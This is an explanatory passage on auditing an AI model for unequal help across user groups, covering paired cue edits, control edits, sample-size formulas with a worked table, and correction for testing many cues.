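An auditor can check whether an assistant gives equally good help by taking requests with known answers and writing a second version of each that adds one cue. Someone else should confirm that both versions are requests for the same thing. The auditor should test several cues for each group, such as names, dialect and a direct statement, because different cues for the same group can have opposite effects. The cues should also appear in different places, since Gupta and colleagues found that position matters a lot.

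Almost any edit changes some replies, so the audit also needs harmless control edits of about the same size. If adding a sentence about the user's background lowers accuracy by four points and adding a sentence about the weather lowers it by three, only about one point can be due to the background. For names, a useful control is swapping one name for another from the same group.

The audit should include requests where the cue ought to change the answer. Otherwise, a model that ignores all context would get a perfect score. Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem when one trained model answered D to 54% of questions without a hint. A model that favours D will seem to resist any hint that names another letter. They also found that the first word or symbol of a reply indicated a different answer from the full reply on up to a fifth of prompts.

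The number of questions depends on the size of the effect. Suppose accuracy is 84% without a cue and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 81%, which is about as large as most effects of rudeness. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power of the test). If each condition uses separate questions, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

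where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.84 and p₂ = 0.81, this is 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1539) / 0.0009, or about 2,500.

Asking the same questions in both conditions requires fewer, because hard questions no longer fall into one condition by chance. What matters then is how many answers change. If a share b of the questions is answered correctly only without the cue, and a share c only with it, the number of pairs needed is roughly

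n = 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)².

| Fall in accuracy | Design | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 84% to 73% | Separate questions | 215 per condition |
| 84% to 81% | Separate questions | 2,500 per condition |
| 84% to 81% | Pairs, with b = 10% and c = 7% | 1,480 pairs |
| 84% to 81% | Pairs, with b = 5% and c = 2% | 610 pairs |

Repeating questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones. If the results of repeated runs of the same question have a correlation of 0.8, then 50 questions run ten times each provide only about as much information as 61 independent questions (500 / (1 + 9 × 0.8)).

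An auditor who tests 20 cues, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect one false alarm even if none of the cues has any effect. Dividing the 5% risk among the 20 tests prevents this, but it raises the number of separate questions needed per condition from 2,500 to about 4,800. With 2,500 separate questions per condition, a finding of no difference would still be compatible with a true gap of about two points in either direction.
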